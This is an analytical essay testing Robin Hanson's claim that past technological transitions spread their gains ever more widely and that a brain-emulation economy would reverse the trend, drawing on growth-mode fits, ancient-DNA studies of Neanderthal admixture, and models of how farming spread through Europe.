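# Who Gains and Who Loses in Technological Transitions, and Why Brain Emulation Might Be More Unequal

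## What is claimed about past transitions, and what counts as gaining?

A technological transition is a change from one main way of living and producing to another that grows much faster. Foraging gave way to farming starting about 10,000 years ago, and farming gave way to industry within the last few centuries. Some writers count the appearance of humans as an earlier transition. Each time, some groups took up the new way of life early and multiplied or grew rich, while others copied them, traded with them or disappeared.

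In a short passage of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that each past transition was more equal than the one before. When humans replaced their near relatives, he wrote, the inequality was huge. All but one subspecies died out, and even the Neanderthals, who left more DNA in living people than any other lost group, contributed only a few percent. Farming was "more equitable" because many of the new farmers were foragers who had switched and who interbred with the farmers invading their land. Industry was more equitable still. The English cities where it began did better than average, but nearby Europe shared widely in the gains, and the rest of the world gained less, though still a lot. Hanson expects the next transition to be less equal. In his scenario, brain emulations (computer models of particular human brains) take over most work, and the descendants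 of a tiny fraction of people dominate the new society.

The passage contains four claims. In them, a first mover is a group that adopts the new way of life before others, and a latecomer is a group that meets it afterwards.

1. Each transition spread its gains more widely than the one before.
2. The spread widened because latecomers became better at copying first movers, and because production came to rest on more specialised work.
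3. A transition to brain emulation would reverse the trend.
4. Most humans could still gain materially from that transition, even as their fraction of influence over the world shrinks.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Gains could have spread more widely for reasons unrelated to copying. The forecast could also be right even if the historical trend is not real, because the forecast depends on how cheaply someone can duplicate a mind and hardly at all on what happened to the Neanderthals.

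### Three eras and their doubling times

Hanson's eras come from an attempt to describe two million years of growth as a few long stretches of steady doubling. In the book he puts the doubling time of the economy or population at roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. The forager figure rests on a short calculation in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. About 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people over two million years, which is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings of about 230,000 years each.

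For foragers and farmers, the size of the economy was in effect the size of the population, because incomes stayed near subsistence and extra food led to more people. Output per person rose far above subsistence only under industry. The farming economy's much faster doubling is therefore evidence of faster population growth, not of better lives.

A formal fit gives less tidy numbers. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, joined an old growth curve *x* to a new one *y* with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). A high *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster curve, and an *a* near zero makes the switch very slow. He got doubling times of 224,000 years for foraging, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. The industry figure is shorter than the observed 15 years because, in this model, the industrial part of the economy would not outweigh the older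 part until 2020. When he simply added exponential curves together, industry's doubling time came out at 15 years, but he needed an extra curve, doubling every 58 years from about 1730, which had no natural interpretation. The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson inferred that farming competed with foraging for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming were complements, each making the other more valuable.

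The dates at the start of the series don't match, which matters for the claim about sharing. Hanson's growth curve places the arrival of humans about two million years ago, but the Neanderthals, his example of a group that lost nearly everything, died out only about 40,000 years ago. That was well into the forager era, and the curve has the same doubling time before and after their extinction.

Scholars also dispute whether history divides into such eras at all, and two or three transitions are very little evidence for settling the question. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, judged most data on premodern growth extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one influential set of estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BC, came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at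 least as well as a long, continuous acceleration. Paul Christiano, in a reply, favoured continuous acceleration because three exponentials need more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve and fit the figures after 1500 badly. David Roodman, in a 2020 analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew such an accelerating curve, on which the farming and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". But when he added random shocks and fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual world output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. Refitted with later data, the model again underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, so the nineteenth century does look like a break. Hanson concedes that his regularities are poorly understood and come from only a few data points. His claim about sharing requires less than his growth curves do, only that new ways of living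 displaced old ones on a large scale, but it still infers a trend from three cases, which allow just two comparisons.

### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, good enough to behave as that person would. The person scanned is called the original. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, Hanson compares emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the software, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the software runs as before.

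For a brain, this would take three technologies. The first is a scan fine enough to show which cells, of which types, connect to which others. The second is a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. The third is fast, cheap computers to run the result. Hanson assumes that the finished model is opaque, and that its owner can copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but cannot splice one person's skill into another person's mind. He guessed in the 2008 article that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Because the technology would reproduce only whole people, and do so cheaply, the choice of whom to scan matters a great deal, and Hanson expects about a thousand originals to account for most ems.

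*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

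All three technologies are far from what a human brain would need. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse, the junction between two neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Complete maps exist for small animals. Google Research announced the largest to date in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which contain more than 166,000 neurons according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026).

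Within days hobbyists had connected the fly map to video games, and Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The forecast therefore concerns a technology that nobody has yet achieved even for a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. The simplest published fly model fills these gaps by giving every neuron identical settings and scaling all connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It does reproduce some simple behaviours. For computing hardware, memory is a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes, when the largest single graphics processor held 288 gigabytes.

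### Three yardsticks

A group can gain from a transition by having more descendants, higher living standards or more influence. Descendants are the later people who trace back to the group. Geneticists usually measure a slightly different quantity, ancestry share, which is the fraction of a later population's genome that comes from an earlier group. Living standards cover what people consume, how healthy they are and how hard they work. Influence is a group's share in shaping what happens, through numbers, wealth or political power.

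Whether Western Europe gained from the industrial revolution, which started there, depends on the measure. In a 2008 blog post, *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson noted that the region held about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and about 4 percent in 2008, a large loss in its share of residents. But many descendants of those Europeans live elsewhere, and Hanson thought that up to half of humanity might have some ancestor among them, which would be a moderate gain. That count is generous, since it includes people who got only a tiny part of their genome from those Europeans. Hanson added that the descendants gained more in economic output. A commenter objected that the inequality worth measuring was one of power, "as vague as that is".

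The objection is fair, and the 2016 passage strengthens it. In 2008 Hanson tried to measure every transition by counting descendants. By his count, at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, invading farmers supplied 20 to 50 percent of the later population in the places he looked at, and Western Europeans multiplied their share by less than 2.5. In 2016 he instead judged the rise of humans by DNA, farming by who converted and interbred, and industry by prosperity. Unlike genes, incomes can spread to people unrelated to the first movers, so switching from genes to incomes would by itself make the latest transition look more equal.

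The forecast uses all three yardsticks, but "descendants" has a new meaning, because ems carry no genes and descend from an original by copying. Living standards and influence can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that humans receive all of a world income of 100 before emulation, and that afterwards the total is 10,000, of which humans receive 5 percent as owners of land and businesses. Their income has risen from 100 to 500, while their share has fallen from 100 percent to 5 percent. Someone who cares about living standards will call that a success, but someone who cares about influence over the future may call it a catastrophe.

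### Between groups and within them

That invented figure of 500 is also a total, so it doesn't show how humans divide the money among themselves. Economic debate is usually about this second kind of inequality. In *Unequal Inequality*, a 2007 post, Hanson complained that public debate focuses on income gaps between families in the same nation, which he considered the smallest of seven kinds of inequality. The others included gaps between species, historical eras, nations and siblings. He quoted an estimate that ending income inequality within every nation would reduce global income inequality by at most a third.

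The claim about transitions is about whose descendants, or which parts of the world, came out ahead. This kind of inequality can rise while inequality within a society falls, and vice versa. If invaders wiped out a native population and then divided the land equally among themselves, the outcome would be as unequal as possible between lineages but perfectly equal within the survivors' society. If every region industrialised on the same day but one family in each came to own all the factories, the outcome would be equal between regions but very unequal within each. Hanson relies on this distinction without spelling it out. In the same chapter, he writes that farming made property more unequal and that inequality has kept growing from era to era, but also that transitions have become more equitable. Given the distinction, both can be true. In his em society, workers earn nearly equal wages,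 but nearly all of them descend from a very small number of people.

### Relative gain

We can compare groups across transitions by their relative gain, which is a group's share of something after a transition divided by its share before. The group gained relative to others if this ratio is above 1 and lost if it is below 1.

If a hypothetical group makes up 5 percent of people before a transition and its descendants make up 40 percent afterwards, its relative gain is 40/5, or 8. Everyone else's share falls from 95 percent to 60 percent, a relative gain of 0.63. Their number still grows, from 950 to 6,000, if the total population rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Relative gain fits descendants and influence, which are shares of a whole, more naturally than living standards, which are levels that can rise for everyone at once.

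For Western Europe since 1500, the measure gives 0.22 for residents (4/18) and at most about 2.8 for descendants (50/18), a little above the 2.5 that Hanson stated. Because no group's share can exceed 100 percent, the measure also has a ceiling that depends on the starting share. A group that starts at 18 percent can never exceed 5.6, while one that starts at 0.1 percent could in principle reach 1,000.

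Differences in the leading group's initial size complicate comparisons between transitions. If first movers start with 0.1 percent of the population in one transition and 18 percent in another, and end with half in both, their relative gains are 500 and 2.8. That looks like an enormous move towards equality, but the relative gains for everyone else are similar, at 0.50 and 0.61. Some of the decline that Hanson saw in first movers' advantages could therefore reflect larger leading groups at the start, with latecomers faring only slightly better than before.

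## Who left descendants when modern humans replaced other humans?

Hanson's statement that all but one subspecies died out covers two events. Early humans of the genus *Homo* spread about two million years ago, which is where his growth curve begins. Much later, from roughly 60,000 years ago, our own species, *Homo sapiens*, moved out of Africa into Europe and Asia, where Neanderthals and other humans already lived.

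The Neanderthal evidence concerns the later event, when *Homo sapiens* met its relatives. Geneticists have almost nothing to measure for the earlier one. *Homo erectus* reached Asia before 1.8 million years ago, but the anthropologist John Hawks points out in *Ghost populations in human origins* that its remains there are either much older than any human fossil that has yielded DNA or come from much warmer places. Nobody can say what fraction of the people alive two million years ago have descendants today, so geneticists can test Hanson's claim only for the later event.

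### How archaic DNA shows up in living people

The Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, overturned the view that archaic humans (Neanderthals and other extinct relatives of *Homo sapiens*) left no DNA in living people. Most geneticists had come to hold that view by the late 1990s, according to *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* (Gopalan, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021).

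People inherit DNA in long pieces, so mutations that are close together on a chromosome tend to be passed on together. When two populations live apart for hundreds of thousands of years, each accumulates its own mutations. If they then interbreed, their descendants carry stretches of DNA full of mutations that other people lack. Each generation, recombination (the shuffling of a parent's two copies of each chromosome) breaks these stretches into shorter ones, so their length gives a rough date for the interbreeding.

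Neanderthals share more genetic variants with people outside Africa than with Africans. Interbreeding would produce this pattern, but so would an old division within Africa's population, if Neanderthals and the later emigrants both came from the same side of it. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, tested these explanations by estimating when Neanderthal genes last entered the ancestors of present-day Europeans. Their estimate, based on associations between neighbouring variants in present-day Europeans, was 37,000 to 86,000 years ago, most likely 47,000 to 65,000, which is far too recent for the old division to explain the pattern. Newer estimates cited by Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, place most of the interbreeding in a single period between about 50,500 and 43,500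 years ago.

Most people without sub-Saharan African ancestry get about 1 to 2.4 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans*. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021) gives 2 to 3 percent. Africans also have traces of Neanderthal DNA, which travellers probably carried south, according to Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*. The Denisovans, a sister group of the Neanderthals known from a few fossils in Siberia and Tibet, contributed about 0.1 to 6 percent of the DNA of people in Asia and Oceania. At the upper end of that range, they contributed more DNA than the Neanderthals did, so Hanson's ranking of the lost groups does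 not hold everywhere.

These figures cover only groups whose DNA has survived in bones. Skov, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting archaic introgression using an unadmixed outgroup*, detected archaic ancestry without an archaic genome by searching for regions dense with variants that a comparison population lacks. The method requires a comparison population without the archaic ancestry, and for Africa there may not be one.

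*Recovering signatures of archaic hominin introgression using ancestral recombination graphs* (Zhang, Biddanda and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method called TRACE that needs neither. It uses a family tree reconstructed for each short stretch of the genome. Most stretches lead back to a common ancestor 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. A stretch from a long-separated group joins the rest of its tree much further back, which leaves an unusually long branch.

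The team applied TRACE to 503 present-day genomes. Scientific American's *Everyone alive may carry DNA from a ‘ghost lineage’ of human ancestors* reports that about 2 percent of the DNA of people outside Africa came from archaic lineages. Roughly 1 percent of the genome matched Neanderthals, and a very small share matched Denisovans. Another 0.5 to 1 percent matched no sequenced genome, and this "ghost" ancestry appeared in every population, including African ones. The ghost lineage split from our ancestors about 800,000 years ago, according to an estimate in Live Science, and interbred with them in Africa more than 50,000 years ago.

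The ghost DNA also appears in "deserts", regions of the genome where living people have almost no Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA. One surrounds *FOXP2*, a gene linked to speech. Geneticists had thought these regions might be uniquely *Homo sapiens*, but the ghost DNA makes that less likely. Patrick Reilly, a computational biologist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that any such method produces some false positives, and the finding still needs support from a second line of evidence.

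In people from Oceania, TRACE also detected DNA from a lineage that split off about 1.8 million years ago. This DNA makes up about 0.002 percent of their genomes and probably reached them through the Denisovans. One outside geneticist suggested that it came from *Homo erectus*. If so, it is the closest thing to a measured genetic remnant of the people living around the time of the earlier event.

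Several groups that died out as separate populations therefore have living descendants. TRACE corrects the statement that the others died out, but their combined share of living people's ancestry is still small, so the estimate of how much modern humans replaced them changes little. An older merger within Africa changes that estimate considerably.

### A fifth of the genome from a second population

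Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, looked for mixing so old that every living person shares it. Comparing populations cannot reveal this mixing, because every population has the ancestry. The researchers instead compared the two copies of the genome that each person inherits, one from each parent.

At any position in a person's genome, the two copies come from a common ancestor, and the further back that ancestor lived, the more differences have built up between the copies nearby. An established method uses the spread of these ancestors' dates to infer how the size of one freely mixing population changed, since two lines of descent tend to meet sooner in a small population. But a population that split and later rejoined can produce exactly the same spread of dates without any change in size. Cousins and colleagues showed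 that the two histories still differ in how the date changes from one stretch of chromosome to the next, and they built a model, cobraa, that uses this information. In simulations, cobraa could distinguish a divided history from an undivided one. It recovered the smaller population's contribution down to about 5 percent, but underestimated large contributions.

They then ran cobraa on one genome from each of 26 populations worldwide. In the best-fitting model, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 290,000 years ago, with 79 percent of present-day ancestry coming from one and 21 percent from the other. Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes are more similar to the DNA that living people inherited from the majority population than to the DNA from the minority population. Cobraa had not used those genomes, so this supports the idea that the division was real. DNA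 from the minority population is less common near genes, which suggests that natural selection removed some of it after the merger. The minority population may therefore have originally contributed more than 21 percent.

That is about ten times what the Neanderthals contributed. If the minority population counts as a lost group, Hanson was wrong to say that no such group contributed more than a few percent. But the merger happened about 300,000 years ago, long after his growth curve begins and long before *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. It also looks more like two populations joining than one displacing the other.

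The separation may also have been incomplete. Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, fitted models to 290 genomes from Africa and Eurasia. The best-fitting models had two ancestral populations that exchanged migrants for hundreds of thousands of years. In the model with the highest likelihood, the second population supplied 70 percent of the ancestry of the forebears of the Nama of southern Africa and 50 percent for the forebears of the other groups, so it was not a minority contributor. Cousins and colleagues assumed complete isolation between the split and the merger, but they accept that the true history was probably more complex.

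Both analyses also found a bottleneck, a period in which few people passed on their genes. Cousins and colleagues placed it in the majority population just after the split, and their model fit the data much worse without it. In the best model of Ragsdale and colleagues, one of the two populations shrank to an effective size of 100, the lowest value they allowed, with an uncertainty range up to 851. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random genetic change. The actual number of people is usually larger.

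Hanson estimates that at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, but these population bottlenecks are weaker evidence of few winners and many losers than they seem. Each bottleneck affected only one of the two populations, and everyone alive also descends from the other. A bottleneck can also occur when a few people settle somewhere new without displacing anyone.

### When tools spread further than genes

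Neanderthals themselves may have come from a partial replacement. Across most of the genome, their closest relatives are the Denisovans, but their mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass on, and their Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons, are closer to ours. Geneticists explain this by interbreeding 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, in which Neanderthals got about 5 percent of their genome from the modern human line. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, estimate 2.5 to 3.7 percent. With a 5 percent contribution, random drift alone would have had a 0.25 percent chance (5 percent of 5 percent) of replacing both the mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome with modern human versions.

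Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposed instead that a population from the modern human line expanded between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, carrying Levallois technology, a way of making stone tools from prepared cores. In this account, the population took in so many local people in Europe that its descendants there, the Neanderthals, had about 95 percent archaic ancestry.

To show that this could happen, Reich simulated Europe as a grid of 400 cells, each able to support 20 archaic people or 40 newcomers. The newcomers entered at one corner. At the advancing edge they were outnumbered and had children with locals. Those children counted as newcomers, multiplied, and moved into the next cell, where they too had children with locals. After 100 generations, more than half of the newcomers' ancestry was typically local. By the end, the population had kept the first newcomers' tools but only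 a small fraction of their genes.

If Reich is right, a first mover's way of life could take over a continent while the first mover's own share of ancestry fell to a twentieth. That would not be a simple replacement, and the newcomers would look like the losers if we counted only genes. Reich suggests that the same expansion could explain the 80 to 20 merger. In Africa the newcomers would have met a more distantly related population, interbred with it less, and kept more of their own genes.

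So far, the simulation shows only that this history is possible. When group membership passed through fathers, the Y chromosome always stayed modern, but the mitochondrial DNA almost always became archaic. Reich could match the real pattern only by giving modern mitochondrial DNA a survival advantage of about 5 percent, and he found no convincing source for so large an advantage. Archaeologists also disagree about whether people invented Levallois technology once or several times.

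### How much did the Neanderthals lose?

The Neanderthals' relative gain is their share afterwards divided by their share before, so it depends on how many of them there were and how many *Homo sapiens* they met. A 2 percent share of today's DNA would be a severe loss if they had once made up half of humanity, but no loss if they had made up 2 percent.

Estimates of Neanderthal and modern human population sizes vary widely. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites a range of 5,000 to 70,000 for the actual number of Neanderthals. For *Homo sapiens* in the Upper Palaeolithic, the period that began around the time of the replacement, *Genetic Evidence of Geographical Groups among Neanderthals* uses 25,000 and 200,000 as extremes. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025)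 reports that some estimates for Eurasia run into the millions, and gives a range of 5,000 to 30,000 for effective size. Li and colleagues revised the Neanderthals' effective size from 3,400 down to about 2,400 after finding that some of the Neanderthals' apparent diversity came from modern humans.

The table takes 2 percent as the Neanderthal share of ancestry outside Africa today.

| Measure | Neanderthals | *Homo sapiens* | Neanderthal share before | Relative gain |
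|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual numbers | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 4.0 |
| Actual numbers | 5,000 | 200,000 | 2.4% | 0.82 |
| Actual numbers | 5,000 | 25,000 | 17% | 0.12 |
| Actual numbers | 70,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 0.31 |
| Actual numbers | 70,000 | 200,000 | 26% | 0.08 |
| Actual numbers | 70,000 | 25,000 | 74% | 0.03 |
| Effective size | 2,400 | 30,000 | 7.4% | 0.27 |
| Effective size | 3,400 | 30,000 | 10% | 0.20 |
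| Effective size | 2,400 | 5,000 | 32% | 0.06 |

Most combinations give a heavy loss, but the results range from a 97 percent loss of share to a quadrupling. Using the 1 percent that TRACE matched to Neanderthals would halve every figure in the last column. Hanson's "huge" inequality is therefore likely but not certain, and nobody can yet estimate its size reliably.

How descendants are counted matters even more, and comparing the two transitions means little unless the same rule is used for both. For the industrial transition, Hanson counted as a descendant anyone with some ancestor among the Western Europeans of 1500. By that rule, nearly everyone outside Africa descends from Neanderthals. With 70,000 Neanderthals and 200,000 *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals' relative gain would then be almost 4 (100/26) instead of 0.08.

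Some ancient *Homo sapiens* populations also contributed little ancestry to people alive today. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) compares its Neanderthals with several individuals from such populations.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

The most widely accepted explanation is that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted Neanderthals for food because they had better tools, a broader diet or larger social networks. *Living on the edge* (2019) notes that some prehistorians dispute whether the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe had any such advantage.

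Vaesen and colleagues asked whether small numbers alone could have driven Neanderthals extinct. They simulated Neanderthal populations with the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, no disadvantage in ability and no competitors. Inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that sparse populations have in finding mates and helpers, were a greater danger. When these effects were strong enough to lengthen the average gap between births from three years to four, a population of 1,000 went extinct within 10,000 years in all ten runs. Four-year gaps are common among recent hunter-gatherers.

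This matters for Hanson's claim because if the Neanderthals were going to die out anyway, their fate is weak evidence of how first movers affect everyone else. But nobody has measured how strong Allee effects were in Neanderthals. Their effective population size had been low for more than 300,000 years, yet they disappeared only after *Homo sapiens* arrived in large numbers. If bad luck alone caused their extinction, that timing was a coincidence. Vaesen and colleagues allow that the newcomers may have contributed by breaking up Neanderthal territory into isolated pockets. In a simulation of Spain and Portugal, Shao and colleagues found that Neanderthals were already declining and living mainly in coastal refuges when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and that a cold period probably sped up the decline.

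New DNA evidence counts against one version of the small-numbers explanation, in which harmful mutations gradually weakened the species. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones, and genetic diversity had not fallen. The best-preserved genome, from about 45,000 years ago, also lacked the long identical stretches that mating between close relatives produces. Allee effects and chance could still have mattered, since neither requires genetic decline.

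The third explanation is absorption. "I think Neanderthals were largely absorbed," the geneticist Joshua Akey told Fuller-Wright. Amadei and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities could replace nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither side had any advantage. The model assumes a practically unlimited supply of newcomers.

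If it happened that way, late Neanderthals should have carried more and more modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with suitable data had recent modern human ancestry. All 13 *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia who lived there more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations. This is possibly because the children of mixed couples grew up in *Homo sapiens* groups. Absorption could then have worked in the other direction, with Neanderthals or their children joining the newcomers.

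The size of the Neanderthal share limits how much interbreeding there can have been. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (Currat and Excoffier, 2004) calculated that free interbreeding would have left an "immense" Neanderthal contribution. Its conclusion that there was no interbreeding was wrong, but very little is needed to explain the observed share. In the model in *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (Neves and Serva, 2012), the best fit was one pair of individuals exchanged between the two populations every 77 generations.

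If *Homo sapiens* had absorbed all Neanderthals on equal terms, the Neanderthals' relative gain would at first have been 1, because each of them would have had the same prospects as everyone else. With 5,000 Neanderthals and 200,000 *Homo sapiens*, this would have left a share of Neanderthal ancestry close to today's 2 percent. With 70,000 Neanderthals, it would have left about 26 percent, and natural selection or later migration would have had to remove more than nine-tenths of that ancestry.

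## Did foragers become farmers, or did farmers replace them?

Hanson's claim that farming spread its gains more widely than the rise of humans did depends on how many foragers took up farming. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he estimates that in Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The rest came from the previous locals, who he thinks learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive.

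Geneticists have sequenced DNA from the bones of Europe's foragers and early farmers, and the proportions there are roughly the reverse of Hanson's. Earlier genetic work was more in line with his view. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) note in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* that studies of mitochondrial DNA once supported a large contribution from local foragers.

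### Europe's first farmers and their neighbours

Farmers from Anatolia, the Asian part of present-day Turkey, had reached the Balkans by about 8,700 years ago and Denmark by about 5,900 years ago. Their DNA differed enough from that of European foragers for geneticists to estimate how much of a later person's genome came from each group. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (Mies and Mathieson, 2026) gives about 80 percent farmer and 20 percent forager ancestry for people of mixed descent in the Neolithic, the period when farming spread. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 1,600 ancient genomes and found that early European farmers rarely had more than 10 percent forager ancestry.

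The dates of the samples may explain part of the difference. Forager ancestry rose over the centuries as farming communities absorbed their neighbours, and the 176 people whom Mies and Mathieson studied lived about 5,500 years ago on average. The 27 of them with less than 10 percent forager ancestry lived earlier, about 7,100 years ago on average. The choice of method matters less, since one standard technique gave an average forager share of 20 percent for the whole group and another gave 16 percent.

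Regions differed widely from these averages. In Britain, incoming farmers replaced the foragers completely, and forager ancestry never recovered. In Portugal, Allentoft and colleagues found early farmers with 27 to 43 percent local forager ancestry, from mixing that had begun only about 200 years earlier. Some Danish farmers had up to 25 percent forager ancestry, but most of it came from foragers elsewhere in western Europe, with whom the farmers' ancestors had mixed on the way to Denmark. Denmark's own foragers contributed little. A high share of forager ancestry among a region's farmers therefore does not prove that the region's foragers became farmers.

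The spread of farming stopped for about 3,000 years at a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. East of it, in Ukraine, western Russia and the eastern Baltic, Allentoft and colleagues found no noticeable farmer ancestry until about 5,000 years ago. The foragers there made pottery, traded over long distances and sometimes fortified their settlements. Colder winters may have made the region poorly suited to Middle Eastern crops. Hanson's summary leaves out the possibility that foragers would neither take up farming nor be replaced by farmers, as happened here during this time.

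About 5,000 years ago, herders related to these foragers began to spread from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and within roughly a thousand years their ancestry had reached most of Europe. Allentoft and colleagues could model these herders as about 65 percent related to foragers from the Middle Don river and 35 percent related to foragers from the Caucasus. Existing farmers contributed more than half of the later ancestry in Spain and Portugal but less than 15 percent in Scandinavia. Hanson counts herding as a kind of farming, so by his definition these latecomers took up farming and then displaced many descendants of the first farmers. Most of the herders who moved west had already mixed with farmers in eastern Europe, so their success was not purely a forager one. Who won and who lost from farming in Europe therefore depends on whether one measures 6,000 or 4,000 years ago.

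### Simulating the farmers' advance

Farming could have spread across Europe because farmers moved and multiplied (demic diffusion) or because foragers copied their neighbours (cultural diffusion). Researchers used to estimate the balance from the speed of the spread, about one kilometre a year. Their estimates of how much copying contributed to that speed ranged from nothing to about 40 percent. LaPolice and colleagues added a second constraint, the ancestry of the people who ended up farming.

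Their first model uses reaction-diffusion equations, which ecologists apply to populations that spread and interact. It tracks three groups along a line 3,000 kilometres long: farmers with farmer ancestry, farmers with forager ancestry, and foragers. At the start, farmers occupy the first 200 kilometres, at twenty times the density of the foragers on the remaining 2,800. People then move at random along the line. Each group grows by up to 3 percent a year, but growth slows as the land fills up, and the land can feed twenty times as many farmers as foragers. Some foragers also learn to farm and join the farmers with forager ancestry.

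The learning rule comes from earlier work by Fort. If a place has *F* farmers and *H* foragers, the number of foragers who convert in each generation is

*f* × *H* × *F* / (*F* + *γH*)

Here *f* is the learning rate, which combines the number of teachers a forager meets with the chance of learning from each. The bias *γ* measures how much foragers prefer to learn from one another. At the front of the advance, where farmers are still rare, the formula is approximately (*f*/*γ*) × *F*, so each farmer converts about *f*/*γ* foragers per generation. When LaPolice and colleagues ran the equations for 100 generations, the final ancestry depended almost entirely on this ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, or one convert for every ten farmers per generation, farmer ancestry fell below half. Farmer ancestry estimated from ancient DNA is above 75 percent across Neolithic Europe, so the true rate must have been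 lower.

Even if few foragers took up farming in each place, they could change the ancestry of a continent, because their children would advance with the farmers and take in more foragers further on. If locals made up 5 percent of the community in each new district, only 0.95^14, or about 49 percent, of the farmers' original ancestry would remain after 14 districts. The same dilution occurs in Reich's simulation of Neanderthal origins.

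The second model simulates individual people instead of population densities. Each person has an age, a location, a way of life and a pair of chromosomes with 247 markers on each copy. All markers start as 1 in farmers and 0 in foragers, so the fraction of 1s in a descendant gives their share of farmer ancestry. Every year people move, compete for food, have children and may die, with death rates based on skeletons from Neolithic sites. Foragers can become farmers, and the probability depends on the learning rate and the proportion of farmers nearby. The researchers set the typical yearly movement at 5 kilometres because this reproduced the known speed of farming's spread, one kilometre a year.

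Within realistic limits, learning and marriage between the groups had little effect on that speed but a strong effect on ancestry. In runs with more learning, farmer ancestry fell more steeply with distance from Anatolia. The team compared these slopes with the ancestry of 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. A learning rate of about 0.1 percent a year, or 2.5 percent per 25-year generation, fit best. At the front, that means about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. By the same formula, with no bias in learning, even a forager living entirely among farmers had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of converting each year.

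Intermarriage could have produced the same slope without any learning, because in the model the children of mixed couples become farmers. About 98.4 percent of matings would then have been within the group. Each estimate assumes that only learning or only intermarriage took place, so each gives an upper limit on that kind of mixing. At these rates, learning accounts for only about 0.5 percent of the speed at which farming spread.

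The estimated learning rate hardly changed when the researchers replaced a square map with the outline of Europe, made mountains impassable, or let farmers move up to ten times faster along the Mediterranean coast. Separate fits to early, middle and late Neolithic people gave 0.07, 0.11 and 0.13 percent a year. The spread between these fits is a better guide to the uncertainty than the published error margins, which are only about 1 percent either side of the main estimate and were calculated as if the model were correct. Distance from Anatolia explains only about 37 percent of the variation in ancestry, so the model leaves out much of what happened locally, and nobody has data on how far prehistoric people moved. But the estimate would have to be several times too low for most new farmers in Europe to have been converted foragers. In the simulations, rates above 0.3 percent a year left most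 of the map with less than half farmer ancestry.

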